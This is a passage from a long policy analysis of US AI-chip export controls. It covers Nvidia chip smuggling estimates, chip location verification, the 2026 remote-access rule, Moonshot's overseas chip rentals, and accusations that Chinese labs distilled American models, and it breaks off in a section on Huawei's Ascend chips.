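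Huang's account has changed. In May 2025 he told reporters there was "no evidence" of smuggling, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* (2025). On 1 December 2026 he began an 11-hour interview with two House committees by saying that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of the committees, said that by the end Huang had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had gone to China. Two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in public that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips.

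This admission is about smuggling in general. On Megaspeed, Huang told senators only that he learned in 2025 that the company might be diverting chips. He maintains that Nvidia obeyed the law and never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them.

Megaspeed says Alice Huang has had no role at the company since August 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*).

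The hearings did not establish how many chips Megaspeed received. Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee said Huang could not recall, or did not know, how many Nvidia had sold to it or what checks Nvidia had made. McGuire considers the number the most important thing the hearings could have revealed. Nvidia's records might not show the total, because Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other companies after Nvidia's block. One possible supplier is Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. Aivres could buy chips without a licence because the rules do not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

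### Estimating the total from the export side

Epoch AI makes two estimates of the amount smuggled in 2024 and 2025. One starts from chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains, and the other from chips on sale in China. Since a smuggled chip normally passes through both stages, the two totals should roughly agree.

The export-side estimate starts with 12 publicly alleged smuggling cases, which total about 282,000 H100 equivalents. The Supermicro case accounts for about 141,000 of these, the Megaspeed case for about 111,000, and the other ten for less than 30,000 combined.

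Some of these allegations may be false, and some chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI applies discounts. It assumes reports are about 80 percent accurate overall. For Supermicro, it assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers were diverted. For Megaspeed, it allows that none of the missing chips may have been diverted.

Epoch AI then divides by the detection rate, the share of diverted chips that journalists or investigators have found. Its median guess is 25 percent, with a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent, though a note to the same analysis gives the top of the range as 60 percent. The guess draws on studies showing that authorities detect about a quarter of tax evasion cases and about a third of corporate fraud cases. Epoch AI expects a higher rate for chips than for drugs, because investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can also uncover earlier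 shipments.

The resulting median is 530,000 H100e. Multiplying that by a detection rate of 0.25 gives 132,500, so the discounts remove slightly more than half of the 282,000 in the allegations. This is approximate, because the median of a calculation with uncertain inputs is not exactly what the median inputs would give. The table divides both 132,500 and 282,000 by different detection rates.

| Detection rate | Total H100e, after discounts | Total H100e, if every allegation is true |
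|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,325,000 | 2,820,000 |
| 25% | 530,000 | 1,128,000 |
| 50% | 265,000 | 564,000 |
| 80% | 166,000 | 353,000 |

Counting every allegation as true roughly doubles the total, while going from the highest detection rate to the lowest multiplies it by eight. Almost all the uncertainty on the export side therefore comes from the detection rate, which is taken from figures for tax evasion and fraud.

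Applying a single detection rate to all cases is also questionable. At 25 percent, investigators missed three H100e for every one they found. Because Supermicro and Megaspeed dominate the documented total, this would mean about half a dozen more operations of their size, or a very large number of small ones. Schemes that spend billions of dollars should be easier to spot than small ones, which would make the true rate higher and the total lower. But both cases took a long time to become public. Epoch AI notes the long gap between BIS's hold on shipments to Company-1 and the indictment, and other investigations may be under way now.

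### Estimating it from the Chinese market

The resale estimate uses a method from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS multiplied the number of dealers in smuggled chips by the number of chips each sells in a year. The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times had found nearly 100 stores claiming to have restricted chips. One dealer told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

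For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The midpoints, on a scale where equal steps are equal multiples, are about 75 dealers and 1,565 chips:

75 × 1,565 ≈ 117,000 chips.

Some Chinese companies arrange their own smuggling without a dealer. Epoch AI guesses that dealers handle 82 percent of the chips, which raises the total to about 143,000. Its estimate for the year is higher, at 169,000, partly because it also uses export-side data and partly because a few very large dealers raise the average.

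The number of dealers is more uncertain for 2025, between 20 and 200. The model also allows for much bigger dealers from April to July, when the United States had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 and Chinese companies had more reason to buy from smugglers. The Financial Times reported over $1 billion worth of smuggled chips in those months, including about $400 million worth from a single seller. Over both years, the resale-based estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

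### Combining the two

Epoch AI combines the estimates by running its model many times. Each run draws a random value from each side and averages them, giving more weight to the export side because indictments contain specific quantities.

| | Median (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Export side | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale side | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

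The combined median is closer to the resale figure, even though the resale estimate has less weight, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values that raise the median when the two are averaged. Averaging also narrows the range, because an extreme draw from one distribution is usually averaged with an ordinary draw from the other.

The narrower range is justified if each method is a fair but noisy measurement. If one of them is wrong, averaging it with the other hides the error. Picking one of the two estimates at random in each run would be more cautious, and would give a 90 percent range of about 200,000 to 2 million. Epoch AI also calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000, but the lower end of its range implies at least a one in twenty chance that it isn't.

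The estimate is still the best available. Its central figure is plausible and would amount to roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

### How it compares with other estimates

| | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Both years, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | as CNAS | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

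CNAS usually rounds its figure to 140,000. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Epoch AI's total is nearly 50 percent higher than ChinaTalk's when measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). This gap is larger than the gap in the number of chips because Epoch assumes that smugglers moved newer models. Epoch estimates that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 belonged to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. The Supermicro indictment supports this, as does the Financial Times' finding that the B200 was the most sought-after chip on the Chinese market.

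The three estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and the resale part of Epoch AI's estimate uses the CNAS method and several of its numbers. If dealers exaggerated their sales to reporters, all three estimates are too high.

In late 2023 CNAS had found relatively little smuggling and expected it to reach thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. It was right that smuggling would grow, but it probably underestimated how much. Its own median estimate for 2024 was above that range, and later estimates for 2025 are at least twice the top of it. The documented cases alone would still fit the forecast, so it was too low only if a good deal of smuggling has gone undetected. The 12 cases in Epoch AI's list involve about 157,000 chips, or nearly 80,000 a year, and leaving out Megaspeed brings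 that down to about 53,500.

### Enforcement

BIS is small for this job. Its fiscal 2024 budget for controlling every kind of export was about $191 million, and its staff numbered in the hundreds. Company-1's purchases were 13 times that budget. BIS therefore depends heavily on manufacturers to check their own customers, even though they lose a sale whenever they refuse one. In the Supermicro case, the compliance staff seem to have done their job, while a co-founder allegedly worked against them.

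The US government was also slow to blacklist Megaspeed, which was the simplest power it had. Singapore's police and customs began investigating the company in February 2025, on their own initiative, over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. Nvidia stopped selling to it that June. The Commerce Department blacklisted it only on 23 November 2026, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026). That was 21 months after Singapore opened its investigation and 17 months after Nvidia stopped sales. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has publicly blamed Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, for the delay.

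Singapore is also investigating Megaspeed and six individuals, according to AsiaOne's *Alice Huang, tied to Nvidia CEO, was barred from re-entering Singapore* (2026). Malaysia's trade ministry denies having cleared Megaspeed and is checking whether the company's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, illegally re-exported chips, according to Tan's *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (2026).

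Prosecutions have become more frequent and much larger. In early October 2026, a week before news of Sun's plea, American prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China. By contrast, an older case on Epoch AI's list, which ended in a plea deal, involved 1,776 H100s.

Conspiring to violate the export controls carries up to 20 years in prison, and BIS can fine a company twice the value of the illegal sales. Its largest standalone fine is still Seagate's $300 million, although the telecoms firm ZTE paid $1 billion in a 2018 settlement. Reselling $2.5 billion worth of servers at even the lower markup of 50 percent would bring in $1.25 billion above their original price. A smuggler who expects to escape detection three times out of four, as Epoch AI's median estimate implies, may well find the risk worth taking.

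### Checking where the chips are

Location verification would let a manufacturer or government find out where a chip is after its sale. The simplest method measures how long the chip takes to respond to a message. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* describes a version in which a distant server communicates with the chip over a secure channel and estimates the chip's position from the travel time.

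Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. That range includes the Malaysian data centres across the border. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem nearer. The method is accurate enough for export controls, which only require telling one country from another.

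Location verification works only if each chip can prove its identity with a secret key that nobody can copy. A disconnected chip will not respond, so officials would know that something is wrong but not where the chip is.

Whether chip tracking is practical is disputed, and Nvidia has been linked to both positions. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements before Congress were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who used to design chips, says that Nvidia representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked about his account. But the Center for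 AI Safety, which campaigns for tracking, quotes Nvidia as calling location software "technically feasible to develop" and points to working prototypes on H100s.

On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's interview with the House committees, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. The announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

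### The Chip Security Act

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025 (Reuters, 2025). It would have required chipmakers to build in location verification before export. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. It gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Location checks would qualify, but so would periodic audits at the buyer's site.

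Rehman, who says she has no legal expertise, objects that buyers can prepare for a periodic audit and that a year is too long to wait. The Supermicro case strongly supports her first objection, because when Supermicro audited Company-1, the company allegedly passed off replicas as the missing servers. Replicas could not have passed a location check. If the Commerce Department chooses audits, it will be requiring a check that smugglers have allegedly already evaded.

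There are also reasonable objections to tracking. In a law-journal note, Shao (2026) warns that the bill's enforcement mechanisms could harm the American chip industry without improving security, and proposes changes to limit the cybersecurity risks. A foreign government might not want its hospitals or ministries to depend on chips that report to an American company.

The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes his approval as the last one needed. McGuire expects Congress to pass all three by the end of the year. A separate rule issued in November requires licences for AI chips going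 to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, so front companies there can no longer buy them without one.

### Could smuggling become negligible?

Scott told the Senate hearing that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Many defenders of the controls similarly think better enforcement could nearly eliminate smuggling.

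So far, the controls have not kept smuggling from growing. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two thirds from 2024 to 2025, and that their total computing power tripled. During that time, newspapers interviewed chip dealers, and officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations promised to crack down.

The documented smuggling took place under weak enforcement and depended on a few very large buyers. It should be easy to notice a company that orders billions of dollars' worth of chips with almost no cash or experience, or one that buys more servers than it has room for. Requiring licences for chip exports to Southeast Asia and checking the location of new chips would make such schemes much harder. Reducing the number of large schemes would matter a great deal, because a Chinese laboratory that wants tens of thousands of identical chips for a single cluster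 cannot easily collect them a few hundred at a time.

Small dealers would be harder to stop. If enforcement ended every large scheme but left 75 dealers each selling 204 chips a year, the bottom of the range that Epoch AI uses, those dealers would still bring in about 15,000 chips a year. That is about 5 percent of the estimate for 2025 and would hardly affect the American lead in total computing power. But 15,000 H100s in one place could repeat DeepSeek-V3's main training run in about a week, and a military programme might need far fewer.

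The figure of 15,000 is also optimistic because it assumes the dealers would not expand. If large suppliers disappeared while demand stayed the same, prices would rise and small-scale smuggling would pay better. Location checks would do nothing about chips already in China, and little about older ones elsewhere unless their owners install new software. A reduction of more than half seems achievable within a few years if the Commerce Department chooses location checks over audits and BIS gets the staff to follow up on chips that fail to respond.

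## Moonshot and Z.ai: reaching American chips and models from abroad

Chinese companies can use American chips without bringing them into China. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, has reportedly relied on Nvidia chips in other countries, renting time on them over the internet. American officials also accuse Moonshot and Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models, of distillation, which means training on the answers of a more capable model. Until November 2026, the export controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, and they still don't cover a public model's answers.

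### Why renting was legal

American export law deals with things that change hands, such as goods, software and technical information. A company that rents computing time receives none of these. It sends its program and data to a data centre, which runs the program on its chips and sends back the results. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing power in this way was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. This position, adopted before anyone was training large language models, survived the chip ban of October 2022.

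From October 2023 the controls also applied to Chinese companies buying chips abroad, but a Malaysian or Thai company could still buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers, as Megaspeed did. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) calls this a loophole, though BIS had knowingly left it open.

Distance is little obstacle to training a model on chips abroad. The 14.8 trillion tokens of text that DeepSeek used for V3 would take up about 60 terabytes at four bytes each. A 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry that in 13 hours, while the training takes weeks. Running a finished model from abroad is nearly as easy, since a signal's round trip between Shenzhen and Singapore adds only about 26 milliseconds.

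There is a reasonable case for allowing rentals, because the chips stay outside China, where Washington can put pressure on their owner, while whoever has a smuggled or stockpiled chip can keep using it. But when a rental contract ends, the customer keeps any model it has trained.

### Kimi K3

In mid-July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as DeepSeek-V3. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that it can process images and take in up to a million tokens at once. On some tests it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which were among the best American models at the time. One of these tests was Arena AI's ranking for front-end code, which produces the part of a website or app that users see. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen,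 2026) links the model to growing American anxiety about a shrinking lead, though beating the American models on some tests falls well short of matching them overall.

On Sunday 19 July, days after the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers. It said 48 hours of demand had pushed it close to the limit of its GPU capacity. Existing subscribers kept their access, and Moonshot promised to admit new ones in batches as it added chips. Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models.

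K3 is expensive to run because it is so large. Its parameters take up 2.8 terabytes at eight bits each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing one copy takes 35 H100s, compared with nine for V3. The working data for each conversation needs further memory. Storing the parameters at four bits each would halve the number of chips needed to hold them. One group of chips can serve many people at once, but Moonshot can only add capacity a whole group at a time.

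The episode is consistent with a country being short of chips, but it is weak evidence by itself, because any company can underestimate demand for a popular product. Moonshot also had a partial remedy, since it released K3's parameters later that month and customers could then run the model without Moonshot's own service. DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud and Huawei's Ascend chips supported K3 immediately.

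### Where Moonshot found its chips

Within a week of the launch, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking the export controls. He wrote on X that the company had acquired servers with GB300s, which are Nvidia Blackwell chips, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

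If Moonshot bought the servers, the seller needed a licence wherever the servers were. But if it only rented GB300s from a Thai company, the rental itself broke no export rule, according to Wiley's account of the law at the time. The government now seems to take a stricter view of some of these arrangements. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, calls the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "significant but contestable" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

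Moonshot may also have rented chips inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report on financing documents that describe a deal signed in August. According to the documents, Moonshot agreed to pay 432 million yuan ($64.8 million) to rent 32 Super Micro servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China. The servers' owner, Lingmeixin, describes itself as a distributor of DJI drones. Lingmeixin bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcohol, and the documents don't show where that company got them.

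Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with Lingmeixin. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Nvidia and Super Micro say they do no business with the companies involved, and Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had obtained an export licence.

If the documents are genuine, they show why renting abroad was attractive. Bloomberg estimates the price at about 4.5 times the going rate in the United States. A laboratory that paid this for all its compute would get about 22 percent as much for its money. By the formula used earlier, that would put it about seven months further behind.

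The supply abroad is also much larger. At the usual eight chips per server, the Qingyang deal covers 256 chips. In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* relayed a CNBC report that Moonshot was in talks with at least one European data centre to lease clusters of 8,000 chips or more, mainly for inference, though it was also interested in training capacity. Depending on the Blackwell model, 8,000 chips have the computing power of roughly 20,000 to 28,000 H100s, at least about ten times that of the cluster that trained V3.

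### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration had tried to limit chip exports worldwide in January 2025, at the end of its term. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips everywhere, with treatment varying by group of countries. The rule also introduced controls on the parameters of certain AI models.

The rule would have affected rentals indirectly. A company in Malaysia can only rent out chips it has imported, so a limit on imports there also limits what Chinese customers can rent. The drawback was that, to constrain China, the United States would have regulated the AI plans of dozens of friendly countries.

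Industry and American allies objected to the diffusion rule. In May 2025 BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. BIS had never enforced it, so the rule provides no evidence about whether worldwide licensing would have worked.

The replacement took 18 months. Meanwhile, Megaspeed kept importing chips until at least November 2025, and Moonshot trained and launched K3. Morrison Foerster also points to confusion over which parts of the diffusion rule were still valid, because some repeated older guidance. BIS did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026.

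### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing chip restrictions.

BIS also disclosed that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics, but by the time the rule appeared, other parts of the government had taken over the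 drafting.

The rule has two main parts:

| | Who needs a licence | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Anyone supplying advanced AI chips to a data centre that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Recommendation systems for online shops and social media |
| Five countries | Anyone supplying advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Buyers with headquarters in the United States, if the supplier files monthly reports |

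"Chinese companies" here means companies that are headquartered in China, including Hong Kong and Macau, or whose ultimate parent is. The remote-access part also covers companies from other countries under an American arms embargo.

The rule still controls chips as goods, based on how they will be used, rather than treating cloud computing as an export. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will rent significant compute to Chinese companies, and in export law "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. The requirement also covers later changes of use. A European company that bought chips for local customers would need a licence to lease 8,000 of them to Moonshot, even though the original sale was legal.

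The licence requirement applies when someone exports or re-exports chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, so it appears not to cover chips that have never left the United States.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". This should be a serious threat to a company that needs each new generation of Nvidia's chips, but it is weaker for one that has bought all the chips it wants.

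### What counts as significant compute

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals 758 H100s, or about 215 B300s. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, 758 H100s would take just over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, and training GPT-4 took more operations than that. Training V3 took far fewer, but its main run would still have lasted nearly five months on those chips instead of 54 days. Moonshot's reported European lease would have been at least 26 times the threshold.

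The threshold is therefore low enough to rule out frontier training at a single site, but it leaves room for experiments and for serving a modest number of users. The rule adds together "linked" data centres, meaning those that share resources and balance their work as a single system, so a laboratory cannot avoid the threshold by renting smaller amounts at several of them. This restriction matters less for running models, because different sites can serve different users without exchanging anything. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be among the main subjects of the public comments, due by 19 January 2027.

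Enforcement will be hard for the same reasons that made smuggling hard to stop. A data centre must find out who ultimately owns its customers, which can be unclear, as Megaspeed's change of ownership in 2023 shows. The exception for recommendation systems, which choose the videos or products people see, adds another difficulty because the same chips can also train language models. Someone would have to check what a customer is running, which is more intrusive than checking where a chip is.

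The licence requirement for the five countries is simpler to police because it applies whoever the customers are. The countries, which the rule describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", include Singapore, where Megaspeed is based, and Thailand, where Kratsios said Moonshot had used GB300s. An American cloud company can still send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence based on location, but it would need a licence to rent them to Moonshot above the threshold. The Commerce Department has also threatened import restrictions and further licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion.

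### What losing the chips would do to Moonshot

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas access, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in November 2026 in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

If Moonshot released a model every twelve months instead of every six, its newest model would be three months older on average, because a company's newest model is on average half a release interval old. Just before a new release, it would be six months older. This assumes that each release catches up as far as before, which seems optimistic for a company with fewer chips.

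The forecast that Moonshot's pace would halve is some evidence that the company depends heavily on chips abroad, and it suggests that domestic chips could not quickly fill the gap. Moonshot also has a reason to play down such a weakness, because it plans to list its shares in Hong Kong early in 2027. But the sources are anonymous and may not share Moonshot's motives.

It is also uncertain whether Moonshot will lose all its access. BIS could grant some licences, data centres could defy the deadline, or Moonshot could find chips elsewhere. Even if the forecast is right about Moonshot, China's lag depends on whichever Chinese laboratory is best at the time. Alibaba or DeepSeek might release a stronger model in the meantime, although both could be short of rented chips too.

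The timing of the next Kimi release may be weak evidence of the rule's effect. K3 came out in July 2026, so at the old pace its successor would follow in January 2027, before the 90 days are over. Moonshot could do most of the training on chips it was already renting. A delay in the model after that would be much better evidence.

### What a model can learn from another's answers

Renting gives a Chinese laboratory the use of American chips, while distillation gives it some of what American companies have already done with theirs. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. The fullest version uses the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and training reduces

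loss = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the teacher gives to token i and qᵢ is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent. A student that sees these numbers learns from one example that the second token was a fair alternative. Someone using a model through its public interface normally sees only the token it chose, so p is 1 for that token and 0 for the others. The student then needs many answers to learn the same preferences.

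Leading laboratories routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. DeepSeek did something similar when it had V3 learn from an early R1-type model. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic says this lets them acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently.

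DeepSeek's R1 paper indicates how much a model can gain from copying a stronger one. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on the 800,000 examples it had collected for R1, and the model scored 72.6 percent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. When the team instead trained the same base model through long trial and error, it scored 47 percent. For a model of that size, copying a stronger model's reasoning worked much better than trial and error and took less compute.

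A good teacher model also saves the student model's developers from building and checking their own training examples. Someone else paid to train the teacher, and its answers are generated on the American company's chips. In this sense, distillation is another way for a Chinese company to use compute it cannot buy.

But the student has to be a strong model already. Qwen had learned language, facts and a good deal of mathematics from ordinary text before it was trained on R1's reasoning. The student also learns only the knowledge that appears in the teacher's answers, which don't reveal how the teacher's developers trained it. Distillation doesn't provide the chips to run the student once it is popular, as Moonshot found when its service was overloaded. Anthropic also says that models distilled without permission lack the safeguards that American companies build in against uses such as developing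 biological weapons.

A laboratory that only imitates other models will also stay behind them, because it cannot learn from a model until that model is available. K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on some tests, which makes it unlikely that K3 is merely a copy. Those wins do not disprove the claim that Moonshot distilled Fable, because developers can learn from several models and add trial-and-error training of their own.

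### The accusations

Kratsios made that claim in July, in the same post as his accusation about chips. Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios alleged large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. Kratsios accepted that distillation can be legitimate but objected to doing it covertly.

Anthropic's counts of suspect exchanges with its Claude models have risen steeply. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. In June it told American senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting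 and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which was published on 10 September and covers December 2025 to August 2026, reported nearly 200 million suspect exchanges. Anthropic attributed them to seven Chinese laboratories, according to WDEZ, an American radio station.

The three figures cover different companies and overlapping periods, so they don't show how quickly distillation grew. Anthropic may also have become better at detecting it. Only Anthropic, a competitor of these companies, can check the counts. Its report partly supports Kratsios, since it mentions one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos class of models.

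Two hundred million exchanges is far more than the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for R1, but it is little text compared with what goes into a new model. At an average of 1,000 tokens per exchange, the total is 200 billion tokens, or 1.4 percent of what V3 was trained on. V3's cluster could process that in about 18 hours. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, it would take about a week. Distillation on this scale could therefore supply much of the last stage of training, where a model learns to reason, write code and act as an assistant, but it could not replace the main training run, which uses most of the compute.

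It is therefore hard to accept, as written, the strongest claim by American agencies, that distillation is the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' development. The NSA, CISA and FBI made the claim in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), inferring it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Distillation may be the core of the final stage of development, but the companies still need a great many chips for the rest.

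The advisory also gets some dates wrong. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released both V3 and R1 by January 2025. It updated them later, so some of the list may refer to newer versions, but most of these American models cannot explain the original results that drew so much attention.

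The case against Moonshot does not have this problem. The agencies say Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 for K3, and data from GPT-4o for the earlier Kimi K2. But their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so not every model on it required deception to use.

Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment when Kratsios made his accusations in July, according to ChinaTechNews.com. China's commerce ministry said the American government's claims about distillation had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). After Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, called such claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder". *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026)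 quotes his argument that the whole industry uses distillation. That is true, but it does not answer the charge about fake accounts. Chinese customers may be more bothered by Anthropic's September report, in which, according to Caixin, the company also accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot, of passing their own users' data to Claude as part of the process.

### The delay of GLM-5.5

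Export controls do almost nothing to stop distillation. American companies rely instead on their terms of use and on technical defences. The three agencies advised them to look for suspicious accounts, share their findings with each other, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that a Chinese laboratory would get fewer useful answers or answers it could not trust.

Z.ai may be an early example of a company held back by such defences. It has delayed its GLM-5.5 model, and unnamed sources attribute the delay partly to American measures against distillation. This would fit the agencies' claim that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. If both accounts are right, Z.ai had come to depend on the output of American models and could not easily replace it.

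"Partly" could mean a little or a lot, however. AI companies postpone models for many reasons, including disappointing tests and a shortage of chips, and an outsider cannot tell how many weeks of delay each one caused. The remote-access rule also arrived within months of defences against distillation, which are not export controls. If Chinese releases slow down in 2027, it will be difficult to say which was responsible.

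GLM-5.5 should provide some evidence. If it arrives late but improves on its predecessor about as much as earlier GLM models did, Z.ai will have found another source of training examples, and the defences will only have delayed the company. Weak results in coding and reasoning, which are among the skills the agencies say Chinese companies took from American models, would suggest those models' answers were harder to replace.

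## Huawei's Ascend chips: building a domestic substitute

Renting chips abroad and training on American models' answers both leave Chinese laboratories dependent on American companies. A good Chinese chip would end that dependence, and Huawei's Ascend line is the closest thing to one. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes about 80 percent of the AI computing power produced in China. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, which together would supply less than 4 percent as much computing power as the chips Nvidia makes that year.

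### From wafer to AI chip

A chip factory builds circuits on a wafer one layer at a time. For each layer, a lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch or deposit material to follow the pattern. The factory cuts the finished wafer into dies. A packaging plant mounts the working dies next to stacks of HBM on an interposer, a thin base usually made of silicon. Thousands of tiny wires in the interposer carry data between the dies and the memory.

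Chinese companies can do all of this, but they are furthest behind in lithography. The wavelength of the light limits how fine a pattern a machine can print in one exposure:

smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

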